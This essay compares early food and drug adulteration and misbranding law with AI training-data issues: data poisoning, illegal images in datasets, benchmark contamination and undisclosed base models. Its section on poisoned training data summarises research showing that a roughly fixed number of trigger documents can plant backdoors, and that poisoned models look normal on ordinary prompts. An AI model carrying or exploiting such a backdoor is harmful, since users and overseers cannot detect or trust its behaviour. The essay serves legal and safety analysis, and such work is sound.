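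Two years later the Coca-Cola Company argued that the caffeine in its syrup was not an "added" ingredient. The company put the caffeine in while boiling the syrup, and each glass of the finished drink contained about 1.21 grains (78 milligrams). Its lawyers reasoned that the caffeine was part of the formula, and that an ingredient that makes a product what it is cannot also be an addition to it. Two lower courts accepted this argument.

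The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that an ingredient in a product's own recipe could not be "added." Justice Charles Evans Hughes pointed out that on this reasoning a manufacturer could put arsenic or strychnine in a food, give the mixture a fanciful name, and defend the poison as part of the recipe. He held that an ingredient was "added" if someone had introduced it artificially. Congress had chosen the word to protect people who sold foods containing natural poisons, and it "did not make the proprietary article its own standard." Hughes also rejected the company's suggestion that leaving out the caffeine would itself be adulteration because it would remove a valuable constituent. A jury would have to decide whether the caffeine could harm anyone, and the amount might matter a great deal.

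In *W. B. Wood Mfg. Co. v. United States*, arsenic got into a food dye from an acid used to make the dye. The manufacturer argued that the arsenic was not "added," because the company had not put it there. AI developers who collect text from the web could make much the same argument about whatever comes with it.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means deliberately planting harmful material where a developer is likely to train on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker would need. They mixed malicious documents into the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish when a particular trigger appeared, a kind of hidden behavior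 called a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents an attacker needs is nearly constant, however large the model and dataset, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 250 documents were enough in the group's pretraining experiments and 100 generally were not. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1.6 parts per million of the largest training run, a slightly smaller proportion than the residue in the Lexington mill's flour.

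A smaller proportion of poison in flour means a smaller dose for whoever eats the bread. In these experiments, adding clean data gave no such protection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites this as evidence that larger datasets do not dilute the risk. The quantity of poisoned data still matters, since attacks using 100 documents generally failed, but a regulator would have to count the poisoned documents rather than calculate their percentage of the dataset.

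Even a count of poisoned examples would be hard to turn into a legal limit. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers inserted gibberish, or French answers where English belonged, into the training data of models of several sizes. A model's sensitivity to the poison depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed.

A simple baseline is the same model trained without the malicious documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) compared poisoned and clean versions of models that turn requests into computer commands. The poisoned models were as capable as the clean ones and behaved normally on ordinary prompts, so a buyer trying one out would probably notice nothing wrong.

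Under the reasoning in the peas case, the product to condemn is the trained model. A document that does nothing on a web page can create a backdoor in a model trained on it. A prosecutor would have to show, as in *Lexington Mill*, that the backdoor could hurt somebody. That might be difficult if the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and easy if it made the model run a destructive command. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, and that their largest model was much smaller than the leading ones.

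The developer of a poisoned model may be a victim too. The 1875 Act excused a seller who could not have discovered a harmful ingredient with reasonable diligence. The American definition of adulteration did not mention knowledge, and the government could seize adulterated goods whoever was to blame. It makes sense to follow the 1875 Act in punishing only developers who failed to screen their data, but, as under the American law, a model with a dangerous backdoor should come off the market even if its developer was careful.

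### Illegal images in a dataset

LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web. Developers have used it to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse, or about one link in every five or six million. LAION, the German nonprofit that published the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024.

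Criminal law sets the baseline here at zero, so we can conclude that the images should not be there without defining good training data or showing that a model became worse. The confectionery rule was similar, since any amount of terra alba made sweets adulterated.

The fault is in the ingredient before any training takes place. It is less clear whether the fault passes to the finished model, since a model keeps only slight traces of most images but may be able to reproduce some. The nearest precedent is the 1906 Act's rule on diseased animals, which condemned food made from them whether or not it would make anyone ill. A law could likewise condemn a model for what it was trained on. Applied strictly, such a law would bar the sale of a model over a single overlooked image among billions. Lawmakers could reasonably limit the rule to developers who had not checked their data against existing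 databases of known abuse images.

### Test questions and synthetic text

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks are on the web, where developers collect them along with other training data, and a model that has seen the answers may score well from memory. Researchers call this contamination, although the questions are harmless and a model may learn something useful from them.

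Of the six food tests, the one about concealing inferiority comes closest to fitting AI models. The government also made that charge against the Lexington mill, arguing that bleaching made its flour look like a better grade. The appeals court found too little evidence for the charge, and the Supreme Court left the point for a new trial. Like the whiteness of flour, a benchmark score is a sign of quality that a maker can produce without improving the product.

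Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions of similar difficulty. In 2024 a team at the data company Scale AI did this for a popular set of school math problems. Some models scored noticeably worse on the new questions, while the strongest models did about as well on both. Finding a benchmark in the training data therefore does not prove that a model's score is inflated.

A few thousand test questions are a tiny fraction of a training dataset of several trillion tokens, but they may be the entire test, so the amount of data does not reveal much. No legal standard limits how much the test and the training data may overlap, or settles whether a reworded question counts. The 1906 rule for drugs would be easier to apply. If a developer's published score were treated as the model's professed standard, the model would be adulterated when it scored clearly below that on new questions.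 The complaint would then be as much about the claim as about the model, so misbranding law would fit at least as well.

Undisclosed synthetic data is harder to call a substitution than glucose in maple syrup, because maple syrup by definition comes from maple trees and no comparable definition requires training data to come from people. The K2 Team included machine-written mathematics, with wrong answers left in, because it expected the material to improve its models. A prosecutor who called such data inferior would have to answer Judge Booth's question. The effect of a given share of synthetic data depends on its quality and on the rest of the mixture, so one has to examine the finished model to find out whether the data helped.

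Section 6 of the 1875 Act would work better when a buyer specifies the training data, because the buyer's request sets its baseline. Suppose a hospital orders a model trained only on text written by doctors. If it receives one trained partly on another model's output, it hasn't received what it asked for, even if the model performs just as well. Most chatbot users make no such request, so for them the issue is whether the developer should have to disclose the synthetic data, not whether the data are impure.

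### What a purity standard would involve

Backdoors and illegal images fit the old law of adulteration because people can see what is wrong with them without defining proper training data. Complaints about test questions and synthetic text in training data would need such a definition. After 1938, food regulators found that definitions were easy to write only for simple, familiar products such as jam. According to the FDA's *Food Standards Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, cookbooks going back more than two hundred years agreed that jam was about half fruit and half sugar. Even so, the Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that a company could sell a product with 25 percent fruit as "imitation jam."

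Setting a standard for bread was much harder. The hearings began in 1941, stopped for the war, and then became a fight over 27 new chemical softeners. Officials doubted that the manufacturer had tested all of them adequately for safety, but the law required them to argue about honesty and fair dealing, so they tried to prove that shoppers who squeezed a soft loaf would wrongly think it was fresh. In one taste test, four out of five women chose the bread with the softener as the fresher. A statistician for the other side interpreted the results differently, but his analysis was so complicated that the lawyers brought him back the next day to explain it. Shortening makers, whose products competed with the softeners, opposed them throughout. The officials eventually kept the softeners out of standard white bread, but in the 1970s the agency relaxed its recipes and encouraged fuller ingredient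 labels instead, as the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations* describes.

Language models have no equivalent of those old cookbooks. Developers change their data mixtures from one model to the next, and a standard based on today's practice could be out of date before the hearings ended. Synthetic data competes with human writing, so publishers with large archives would have the same reason to want it excluded that dairy farmers had to want margarine taxed. A short list of banned materials, like the one for confectionery, would avoid most of these arguments.

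## Misbranding: false and misleading statements

A misbranding charge avoids most of the arguments about purity because the product is judged against the seller's own claims. The government lost the Bred Spred case partly because it couldn't say what the spread was inferior to. If the label had promised 45 percent fruit, prosecutors would only have needed to compare the contents with the label.

Misbranding and adulteration can each occur without the other. Good vinegar is misbranded if the label misdescribes it, and bread with a dangerous amount of arsenic is adulterated even if the label states the exact amount. The 1906 Act left it unclear which false statements counted as misbranding.

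### Claims about contents and claims about cures

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Johnson* (1911) concerned a set of medicines shipped from Missouri to Washington, D.C., as "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer." The set included three kinds of "Cancerine" and a blood purifier that supposedly gave splendid results against cancer. The labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act." According to the indictment, Johnson knew the medicines were worthless.

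Section 8 of the Act prohibited any label statement "regarding such article, or the ingredients or substances contained therein" that was "false or misleading in any particular." The Court assumed the cancer claims were false or at least misleading but still ruled for Johnson.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes read the section as covering only statements about what a product was, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. He reasoned that a false statement about ingredients ordinarily means a false statement about what they are, so the words about the article as a whole should have the same limit. The Act's specific examples supported this reading, since false places of origin, imitations, substituted contents and undisclosed drugs such as morphine were all matters of past fact and not "an estimate or prophecy" about effects. Congress had also left the Bureau of Chemistry to determine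 whether a product was misbranded, which made sense for ingredients but hardly for medical results. Finally, the Act punished honest mistakes. Holmes thought it natural to put that risk on a seller who got the contents wrong, but unlikely that Congress meant to punish "mistaken praise."

He allowed that a label promising a cure could still have been a false statement about contents if the bottles had held only water, because it might have implied that they held something else.

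Justice Hughes and two colleagues dissented. Hughes pointed out that the Senate had passed a version of the bill limited to "constituent ingredients," and that Congress had then widened it by adding the words "such article, or." Makers of patent medicines rarely disclosed their ingredients, so a rule that excluded claims about effects would not cover most of what they printed. Officials had already brought nearly thirty cases over such claims in which the defendants pleaded guilty or offered no defense, including one over a remedy also called Cancerine. Hughes accepted that doctors disagreed about many treatments and would have acquitted anyone whose claim was a matter of opinion, but he did not think that covered a "cure" every doctor would call worthless.

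Hughes made the stronger argument about what Congress meant. But Holmes's worry about punishing honest mistakes was harder to dismiss, and Congress took account of it when it changed the law.

### When sellers believe their own claims

The Sherley Amendment of August 1912 made a drug misbranded if its package carried a claim about its "curative or therapeutic effect" that was "false and fraudulent." Requiring fraud as well as falsity weakened the law considerably in practice.

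The label on Eckman's Alterative, the medicine in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States of America* (1916), listed its alcohol content as 14 percent by volume, and nobody disputed the figure. But a leaflet in each package claimed that the medicine prevented pneumonia and would cure tuberculosis, for which no reliable drug then existed. Buyers could learn the alcohol content from the label without learning that the medicine would not cure them.

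Hughes, this time writing for the Court, upheld the amendment and the government's seizure of the bottles. He held that the amendment covered the leaflet as well as the label, and that the government had to prove "actual intent to deceive," though intent could be inferred from the circumstances. Congress had deliberately excluded claims on which doctors honestly differed.

Sincere belief therefore became a defense. Prosecutors who had shown that a medicine did nothing still had to show that the seller meant to deceive people. The rule rewarded ignorance, since a seller who tested his medicine and found it useless would lose the defense.

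The defense didn't always work. In 1915, a jury in *United States v. American Laboratories* convicted the maker of "Bad-Em Salz," which argued that Congress could not make it a crime to proclaim one's belief in a medicine. But according to the FDA, the government lost several cases against egregious products, even as its seizures of misbranded and adulterated drugs increased in the 1920s and 1930s. In the 1930s, it lost a case over Banbar, a horsetail extract sold to diabetics, because it could not convince the jury that the seller intended fraud.

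The 1938 Act dropped the requirement of fraud for misleading drug labels. *From Stables to Statutes* (Hull, 2025) explains that prosecutors today generally have to prove intent to defraud or mislead only for a felony, while the lesser offense requires no intent. Defendants in felony cases still raise the old defense that they believed in their drugs. In 2016, a man accused of selling misbranded drugs through his websites told the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire that he planned to make this argument.

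### True words that mislead

The Sherley Amendment applied only to medical claims. The original phrase "false or misleading" still governed statements about contents, and the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted it broadly in a 1924 case about 95 barrels of vinegar.

The Douglas Packing Company made vinegar from fresh apples between late September and mid-December. For the rest of the year it used dried apples, which had lost about 80 percent of their water. It soaked them in about as much water as they had lost, ran more water through to carry off the soluble matter, and fermented the liquid as usual. The label on the barrels read "Excelsior Brand Apple Cider Vinegar made from selected apples."

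Chemists found almost no difference between the two vinegars apart from a trace of barium in the one made from dried apples. The government did not claim that the barium was harmful or that this vinegar was inferior, and both sides agreed that the company had acted in good faith. The trial judge rejected the adulteration charge but found the vinegar misbranded. An appeals court reversed his judgment and the Supreme Court restored it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding and alleged adulteration of vinegar*.

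Justice Pierce Butler wrote that people can be deceived by statements "not technically false or which may be literally true." People commonly understood cider to mean juice pressed from apples, but more than half of this vinegar was water that did not come from apples. The phrase "made from selected apples" was true, but it contributed to the deception because it did not indicate that the apples had been dried. Neither the company's good faith nor the vinegar's quality made a difference.

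Under Butler's ruling, the company was liable only because it had misdescribed the vinegar itself. The Act did not require it to disclose how it made vinegar, so merely leaving out the method would have been lawful.

### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor's launch of Composer 2, the coding model it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, shows how these rulings might apply to an undisclosed base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (March 2026) described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and attributed the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run, which provides a far stronger base." The post does not mention Kimi, but it links to a technical report that does.

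According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn discovered the base model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed it and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5." The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026), however, credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base." Rush later named Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's site, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, and thanked the team behind it.

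A false statement about a base model would be a statement about contents, so it would count as misbranding even on Holmes's narrow reading. But a false statement is hard to find here. Cursor did carry out the pretraining it described, and a reader who knew the jargon might have gathered from the word "continued" that the company had started with an existing model. Composer 2 is a brand name and, like Bred Spred, describes nothing in particular.

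Sanger came closer to a false statement in an interview with Bloomberg. According to The Decoder's paraphrase, he said the model was trained exclusively on code. Kimi K2.5 is a general model that also handles images and video, and the data Cursor added were mostly but not entirely code. If the paraphrase is accurate, the claim might loosely describe Cursor's own training, but it was wrong about the finished model. The 1906 Act would not have applied to a claim made in an interview, because it covered only what sellers put on or in the package.

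Fraud would be hard to prove. VentureBeat suggests two motives for keeping quiet: investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion on the understanding that it was a research company, and many business and government customers worry about Chinese technology. The previous model, Composer 1.5, had also blocked the kind of interception Fynn used. But a company determined to hide the model's origin would probably have changed the model's name, and Cursor admitted the connection the same day. Under a rule like the Sherley Amendment, Sanger's explanation that the omission was an oversight might well succeed as a defense.

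The vinegar ruling offers a stronger case against Cursor. A reader who had never heard of Kimi would naturally take the "far stronger base" to be Cursor's own work. Cursor could answer that its starting point was a method of production, which Butler said a seller need not disclose. It could add that its reinforcement learning adjusted Moonshot's full set of weights, as the *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains. But adjusting the weights does not erase what the model had already learned, and Composer 2 still has the structure of Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion weights. Moonshot's model is therefore more like an ingredient, as water was in the vinegar, than a method of production.

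Cursor's silence about its base model would still have to matter to buyers. A bank that bars Chinese models would care a great deal who trained the base model, but someone choosing a coding tool for its price and speed may not. The case for misbranding is therefore strongest where Cursor was selling to customers like the bank.

The only rule that explicitly required naming the base model was a term in a private license. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), requires a company to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot also released K2.5 under a modified license, and VentureBeat thinks Cursor may not at first have met its attribution terms. Moonshot called Cursor's use authorized. Buyers can't rely on such a rule, because its purpose is to give the supplier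 credit and the supplier can waive it.

### "Open source," "licensed" and benchmark scores

"Open source" is also a claim about what a product is, but people disagree about its meaning. Both VentureBeat and The Decoder call Kimi K2.5 open source. When Moonshot released Kimi K2, Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list about the license's display requirement, which people were already debating elsewhere. The Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI requires detailed information about the training data as well as the code and weights. Many models marketed as open source would not meet this definition.

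Butler could rely on the common meaning of "cider," and the Department of Agriculture had published a definition of cider vinegar that agreed with him. No official definition of "open source" binds AI developers, and many users take the term to mean only that they can download the weights. A court could act most confidently against a developer whose claim was false under every common meaning, for example if nobody outside the company could obtain the weights.

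A claim to have used only licensed data is easier to define, but it can be true and still mislead. Adobe advertised its image generator Firefly as trained on licensed stock images and material free of copyright. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of the training images were themselves AI-generated, some with Midjourney, a rival generator trained on pictures from the open web. Contributors had licensed those images to Adobe, so its description was arguably accurate. But a customer who chose Firefly to avoid unlicensed work might reasonably feel misled, much like the buyer of vinegar made from dried apples.

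A developer may also make such a claim in good faith after a supplier has lied about its rights. The developer would be liable under the 1906 Act's rule for contents, but not under a rule that requires fraud. Holmes thought it natural for a seller to bear this risk. Liability seems reasonable here because the developer chose to make the promise and customers pay for it.

A benchmark score is a claim about performance, but unlike a promise to cure cancer, it records the result of a test already run, so it raises less of Holmes's difficulty with prophecy and opinion. It can still mislead. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks by typing commands. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 with Anthropic's ordinary coding software and 65.4 with an optimized setup, so Composer 2 ranks above or below it depending on the setup.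 Cursor disclosed in a footnote which software it used for each company's models and explained that it took the higher of two available scores for its rivals. That disclosure is probably enough for an engineer, but perhaps not for someone who only glances at the chart.

Contamination is harder to deal with in a footnote. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, after it found that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. A developer that knew its own model could do this and still advertised the score would be acting fraudulently, while one that had never checked would be like a medicine seller who had never tested his remedy.

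Cursor tested its model on a private benchmark, CursorBench, drawn from its engineers' real work. Because the benchmark is private, its answers are unlikely to have leaked into other companies' training data, but outsiders cannot repeat the test. In the Eckman's case, Hughes held that sellers with superior knowledge of their products "may be held to good faith" in what they claim. A company that writes, runs and marks its own test has that kind of superior knowledge. However, "frontier-level" is close to what Holmes called praise, and a court would probably want a more specific claim before finding it false.

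### What existing deception law covers

Federal law already prohibits many false claims about AI, without a list of required ingredients. In March 1938, three months before the 1938 Act, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair business practices, authority over deceptive practices in most industries. Under the commission's policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The policy covers claims about both contents and performance, including true statements that create a false impression.

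The commission does not have to prove intent, and it requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A developer who never checked a claim about its data or test scores therefore cannot plead ignorance, although a seller could under the Sherley Amendment.

The commission has used these powers against claims about training data. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of falsely claiming to have trained it on millions of faces. According to the complaint, the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. In April 2025 the commission brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. A test on general writing had found 53 percent accuracy. Workado also claimed to have developed the tool with material such as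 blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the commission alleged that the underlying model had been trained to handle only academic writing. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, but the complaints treated training data as something a company can misdescribe, as a grocer can misdescribe syrup.

The commission can order a company to stop making a claim, but getting customers' money back is harder. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of its main ways of doing so. *Top Food and Drug Cases 2021* (2022) says the decision has broad implications for every industry the commission covers.

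Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark and false advertising statute. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the juice company POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over a "Pomegranate Blueberry" drink that was more than 99 percent apple and grape juice. Coca-Cola had argued that federal food labeling rules permitted the name and barred the suit. By the same logic, an AI developer could publish every summary a labeling law required and still face a claim that its advertising misled people.

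The Lanham Act also prohibits false statements about a product's origin, but this provision would be less useful to a company whose base model someone else had sold without credit. In 2003 the Supreme Court considered a company that had edited an old television series and sold the videotapes as its own work. The Court held that the company was the "origin" of the tapes because it had produced them, even though others had created most of their content. Cursor could similarly argue that it is the origin of Composer 2.

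These laws apply to what sellers communicate, and only occasionally to what they leave out. The Federal Trade Commission decided in 1984 that International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn owners properly that its tractors' fuel tanks could spray hot gasoline when a driver opened the cap. A half-truth can deceive because what the seller says leads people to assume something about the rest. Complete silence usually creates no such impression, and proving it unfair requires evidence of substantial harm, which is hard to provide when the missing fact is where some text came from.

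IntelliVision would have faced no charge about its training images if it had never mentioned them. Patent medicine makers had the same option under the 1906 Act, which let them keep every ingredient secret except eleven listed drugs. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, has a publicly known base, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data used for its further training as undisclosed. Nobody can bring a misbranding case over that, because Cursor has made no claim about the data that could be false. A ban on false statements can work without an official list of ingredients, but it gives a cautious developer good reason to say as little as possible.

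## Which ingredients labels had to name, and what the labels changed

Lawmakers can require an ingredient declaration to stop sellers from keeping quiet about what a product contains. The 1906 Act required medicine labels to declare only the eleven listed drugs, though people often credit it with a broader requirement. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, for example, writes that producers had to disclose "any adulterants, preservatives, or narcotics."

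### From eleven drugs to full lists

The Act, as reproduced by ProCon, treated a medicine as misbranded if its label did not give the "quantity or proportion" of any alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, alpha eucaine, beta eucaine, chloroform, cannabis indica, chloral hydrate or acetanilide, or of anything derived from them. The eucaines were synthetic substitutes for cocaine, and chloral hydrate was a sedative. Acetanilide was a cheap painkiller, common in headache powders, that could poison the blood. Food labels had to declare the same drugs, except alcohol.

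The list left out many unpleasant ingredients. *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* (Troesken, 2010) gives the formula of Saul's Catarrh Remedy, an inhalant that supposedly cured tuberculosis: benzine, chloroform, sulfur, ammonia and distilled spirits. The Act would have required the label to state the amounts of chloroform and alcohol, but not to mention the benzine.

The 1938 Act required drug labels to name every active ingredient and food labels to name every ingredient, although manufacturers could list some simply as "spices" or "flavoring". Foods with a standard of identity were mostly exempt because they had an official recipe. FDA rules later required manufacturers to list ingredients in descending order of weight. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required a nutrition panel on most packaged food and ended the exemption for standardized foods.

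In 2004 Congress again required labels to name hazards, this time eight major food allergens in plain words: milk, eggs, fish, shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat and soybeans. A law signed in April 2021 added sesame from January 1, 2023, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Sesame was usually on the label already, since the FDA had always required manufacturers to list it as an ingredient, with a few exceptions. The allergen laws mainly made such ingredients easier to find by letting shoppers look for one familiar word.

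### What each design lets a reader do

| Design | Example | What a reader can do | What the label omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazards | The 1906 drug list, allergen statements | Avoid a known danger without understanding the rest of the product | Any danger that lawmakers left off the list |
| Full list | Ingredients in order of weight | Look for anything that matters to that reader | Usually the exact amounts, and what the ingredients do |
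| Measured properties | Calories and salt on a nutrition panel | Compare two products on the same scale | Where the contents came from |

A full ingredient list helps people lawmakers did not have in mind, such as someone allergic to kiwi or a vegetarian avoiding gelatin, though the vegetarian has to know what gelatin is made from. Listing ingredients by weight can also mislead a reader looking for dangers, because a drug that is potent in small amounts would come near the end.

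*Who Reads Food Labels?* (2020) reports that people who know more about nutrition or have chronic illnesses use labels more, while people who eat a lot of fat are less likely to check the fat content. The paper also cites a comparison of several kinds of label information, including ingredient lists and nutrition panels, in which using health claims was associated with the largest improvement in diet. These are correlations, and people who care about their diet probably read more labels in the first place.

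### Opiate medicines after 1906

Histories of drug policy often repeat an estimate, found in David Musto's *The American Disease*, that sales of patent medicines containing opiates fell by a third after labels became compulsory. It is unclear how much of that drop the labels caused, since some people might have stopped buying these medicines anyway.

Other things also reduced sales. A 1972 history by Edward Brecher, reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, describes a modest decline in opiate addiction from a peak in the 1890s to 1914, so the decline began before the Act. Brecher attributes it to the labels together with the campaign for the Act and efforts to persuade families to avoid opiates. According to the National Library of Medicine, newspapers, magazines and the American Medical Association attacked "soothing syrups" for babies over the morphine and opium in them, and druggists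 pledged to stop selling the syrups over the counter. The Harrison Act of 1914 then made such sales illegal.

Total sales of patent medicines did not fall. Troesken calculates that the average American spent $12.69 a year on them in 1889, $26.07 in 1919 and $44.89 in 1939, all in 2009 dollars. Sales of opiate medicines could have fallen without much effect on these totals, because less than a quarter of the medicines on the market in 1879 contained opiates. If those medicines had a quarter of the sales, losing a third of their business would have reduced the total by only 8 percent. The totals are a better test of the alcohol labels, since so many of the medicines contained alcohol and had to declare it. They show no sign that the labels discouraged buyers, though Prohibition may have led some drinkers to buy the medicines for their alcohol in the 1920s.

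Troesken's explanation for the growth suggests that even a good label would have done little to reduce it. He supposes that a sick person estimates the chance that the next medicine will work as

π = 1 / (κ + f)

where κ is the person's medical knowledge, starting at 1 for complete ignorance, and f is the number of failures the person has seen. The person will pay up to that chance multiplied by the value of a cure. If a cure is worth $500, someone with no knowledge will pay up to $250 after one failure, $167 after two and $125 after three. The amount keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. At a dollar a bottle, this person goes on buying until about 500 medicines have failed. Someone with κ at 100 would still go on until about 400 had.

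The formula is an assumption, and Troesken shows that with a different one the buyer would give up after five failures. But the original formula fits an industry that sold useless products for more than a century. Parents could learn from the morphine content on a label that a syrup was dangerous, but not whether it worked. They might therefore have switched to another syrup rather than stopped buying syrup, which would explain how opiate sales could fall while total spending rose.

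Some manufacturers changed their recipes. The General Conference Bulletin (1909) reports that a speaker at a church conference that June read out a patent medicine label marked "Revised Formula." The revised medicine was 39 percent alcohol. Points' *When the Medicine Man Comes Knocking* describes how the makers of Lash's Bitters replaced the words "Purity Guaranteed" on their label with the alcohol content, 21 percent. These two examples are limited evidence, and they don't show how many manufacturers removed opiates from their products.

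### Shoppers and manufacturers today

Researchers have studied modern food labels much more carefully. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies published after 1990, from 11 countries. Each study tested how a label affected what people ate or bought, or what manufacturers put in their products.

| Outcome | Change with labels | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
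|---|---|---|---|
| Energy people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy choices | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

Labels changed some parts of shoppers' diets but not others. World Obesity's *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* reports that labels did not significantly change how much sodium, saturated fat, carbohydrate, protein, fruit or whole grain people consumed. Manufacturers still reduced the sodium in their products. A manufacturer may worry about how a number on the label will look to retailers or journalists, or may change a recipe before shoppers have had time to react. Reformulation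 also helps people who never read labels.

The trans fat figure is by far the largest, but it comes from three studies, and manufacturers had other reasons to remove trans fat, including bad publicity and the threat of bans. The evidence on manufacturers also covers only part of the world. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023) reviewed 39 studies of how the industry responds to front-of-pack labels, and 21 of them were about Australia and New Zealand.

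A short warning seems to affect shoppers more than a set of ratings. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 156 studies, 101 of them randomized trials. Traffic light labels, which color each nutrient red, amber or green, multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5. Warnings that a product was high in a particular nutrient multiplied them by 3.61. If a quarter of shoppers would have chosen the healthier product anyway, traffic lights would raise that share to a third and warnings to about 55 percent. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (2025), which models the two kinds of label in England, assumes their effects stay constant because there was no evidence on whether they change over time.

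These reviews examined nutrition labels, which report measured properties or warn about them, so they provide much less support for ingredient lists. The campaigners who compare a training data summary to the nutrition panel on a cereal box are therefore relying on evidence about a different kind of label.

### Sesame

The sesame rule made some products worse for the people it was meant to protect. Bakeries often make several kinds of bread on the same equipment, so traces of sesame get into bread made without it. Once the law classed sesame as a major allergen, bakeries had to keep those traces out. They couldn't simply list sesame as an ingredient of bread made without any, because the label would have been false. But they could add a little sesame flour to the dough and declare it.

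Some companies added sesame flour to their products. The allergy charity FARE objected to bakeries and restaurants doing this. According to the Allergy & Asthma Network's *Sesame Allergy and Food Labels* (2021), a page it has since updated, companies said adding sesame was simpler and less expensive than avoiding cross-contact. Califf (2023), writing as head of the FDA in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages*, said the agency did not support the practice but that it complied with the law. He added that other manufacturers had set aside sesame-free plants or equipment, so the rule also did some good. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned the FDA about the added sesame. According to Healio's *Advocacy groups disappointed in FDA sesame allergen decision* (2023), campaigners were unhappy with the agency's July 2023 reply.

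Shen and colleagues describe the episode as over-reporting, in which companies list sesame because they are unlikely to be penalized for listing too much. Califf's account is more worrying. He describes companies that added sesame to their food to match the label, which left people with sesame allergies fewer products to choose from.

The rule made this easy because it requires labels to declare only whether a food contains sesame, not how much. A bread with a pinch of sesame flour carries the same declaration as a sesame bagel. The 1906 Act required labels to state the amount of each drug, so a manufacturer who added more morphine would have had to print a larger number.

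### Who read the labels

Before 1906, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Images from the History of the Public Health Service*, people learned about medicines from doctors, pharmacists, hearsay or bad experiences. Doctors and pharmacists remained important after the Act because someone had to explain why people should avoid acetanilide.

Chemists published the contents of medicines long before the law. Albert Prescott, a chemistry professor at the University of Michigan, drew attention to a survey of 938 secret remedies, 52 percent of which contained only harmless or inert ingredients. Troesken also relies on reports by the state of Massachusetts from 1886 and 1897. Compulsory ingredient statements saved chemists some of this work and gave them claims to check. Medical journals warned doctors about particular products, and magazines such as *Collier's* passed the warnings on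 to the public. The druggists who stopped selling soothing syrups protected customers who had never read a label.

Rivals also used labels in their advertising. In an advertisement from soon after the Act, held by Utah Digital Newspapers, the makers of Chamberlain's Cough Remedy explained that labels now had to state any chloroform, opium, morphine or other habit-forming drug. Their label mentioned none, which they said proved what they had always claimed. This was a good argument, because the absence of these drugs from a label became informative once manufacturers could no longer leave them out. But this applied only to the listed drugs, so Saul's did not have to declare its benzine.

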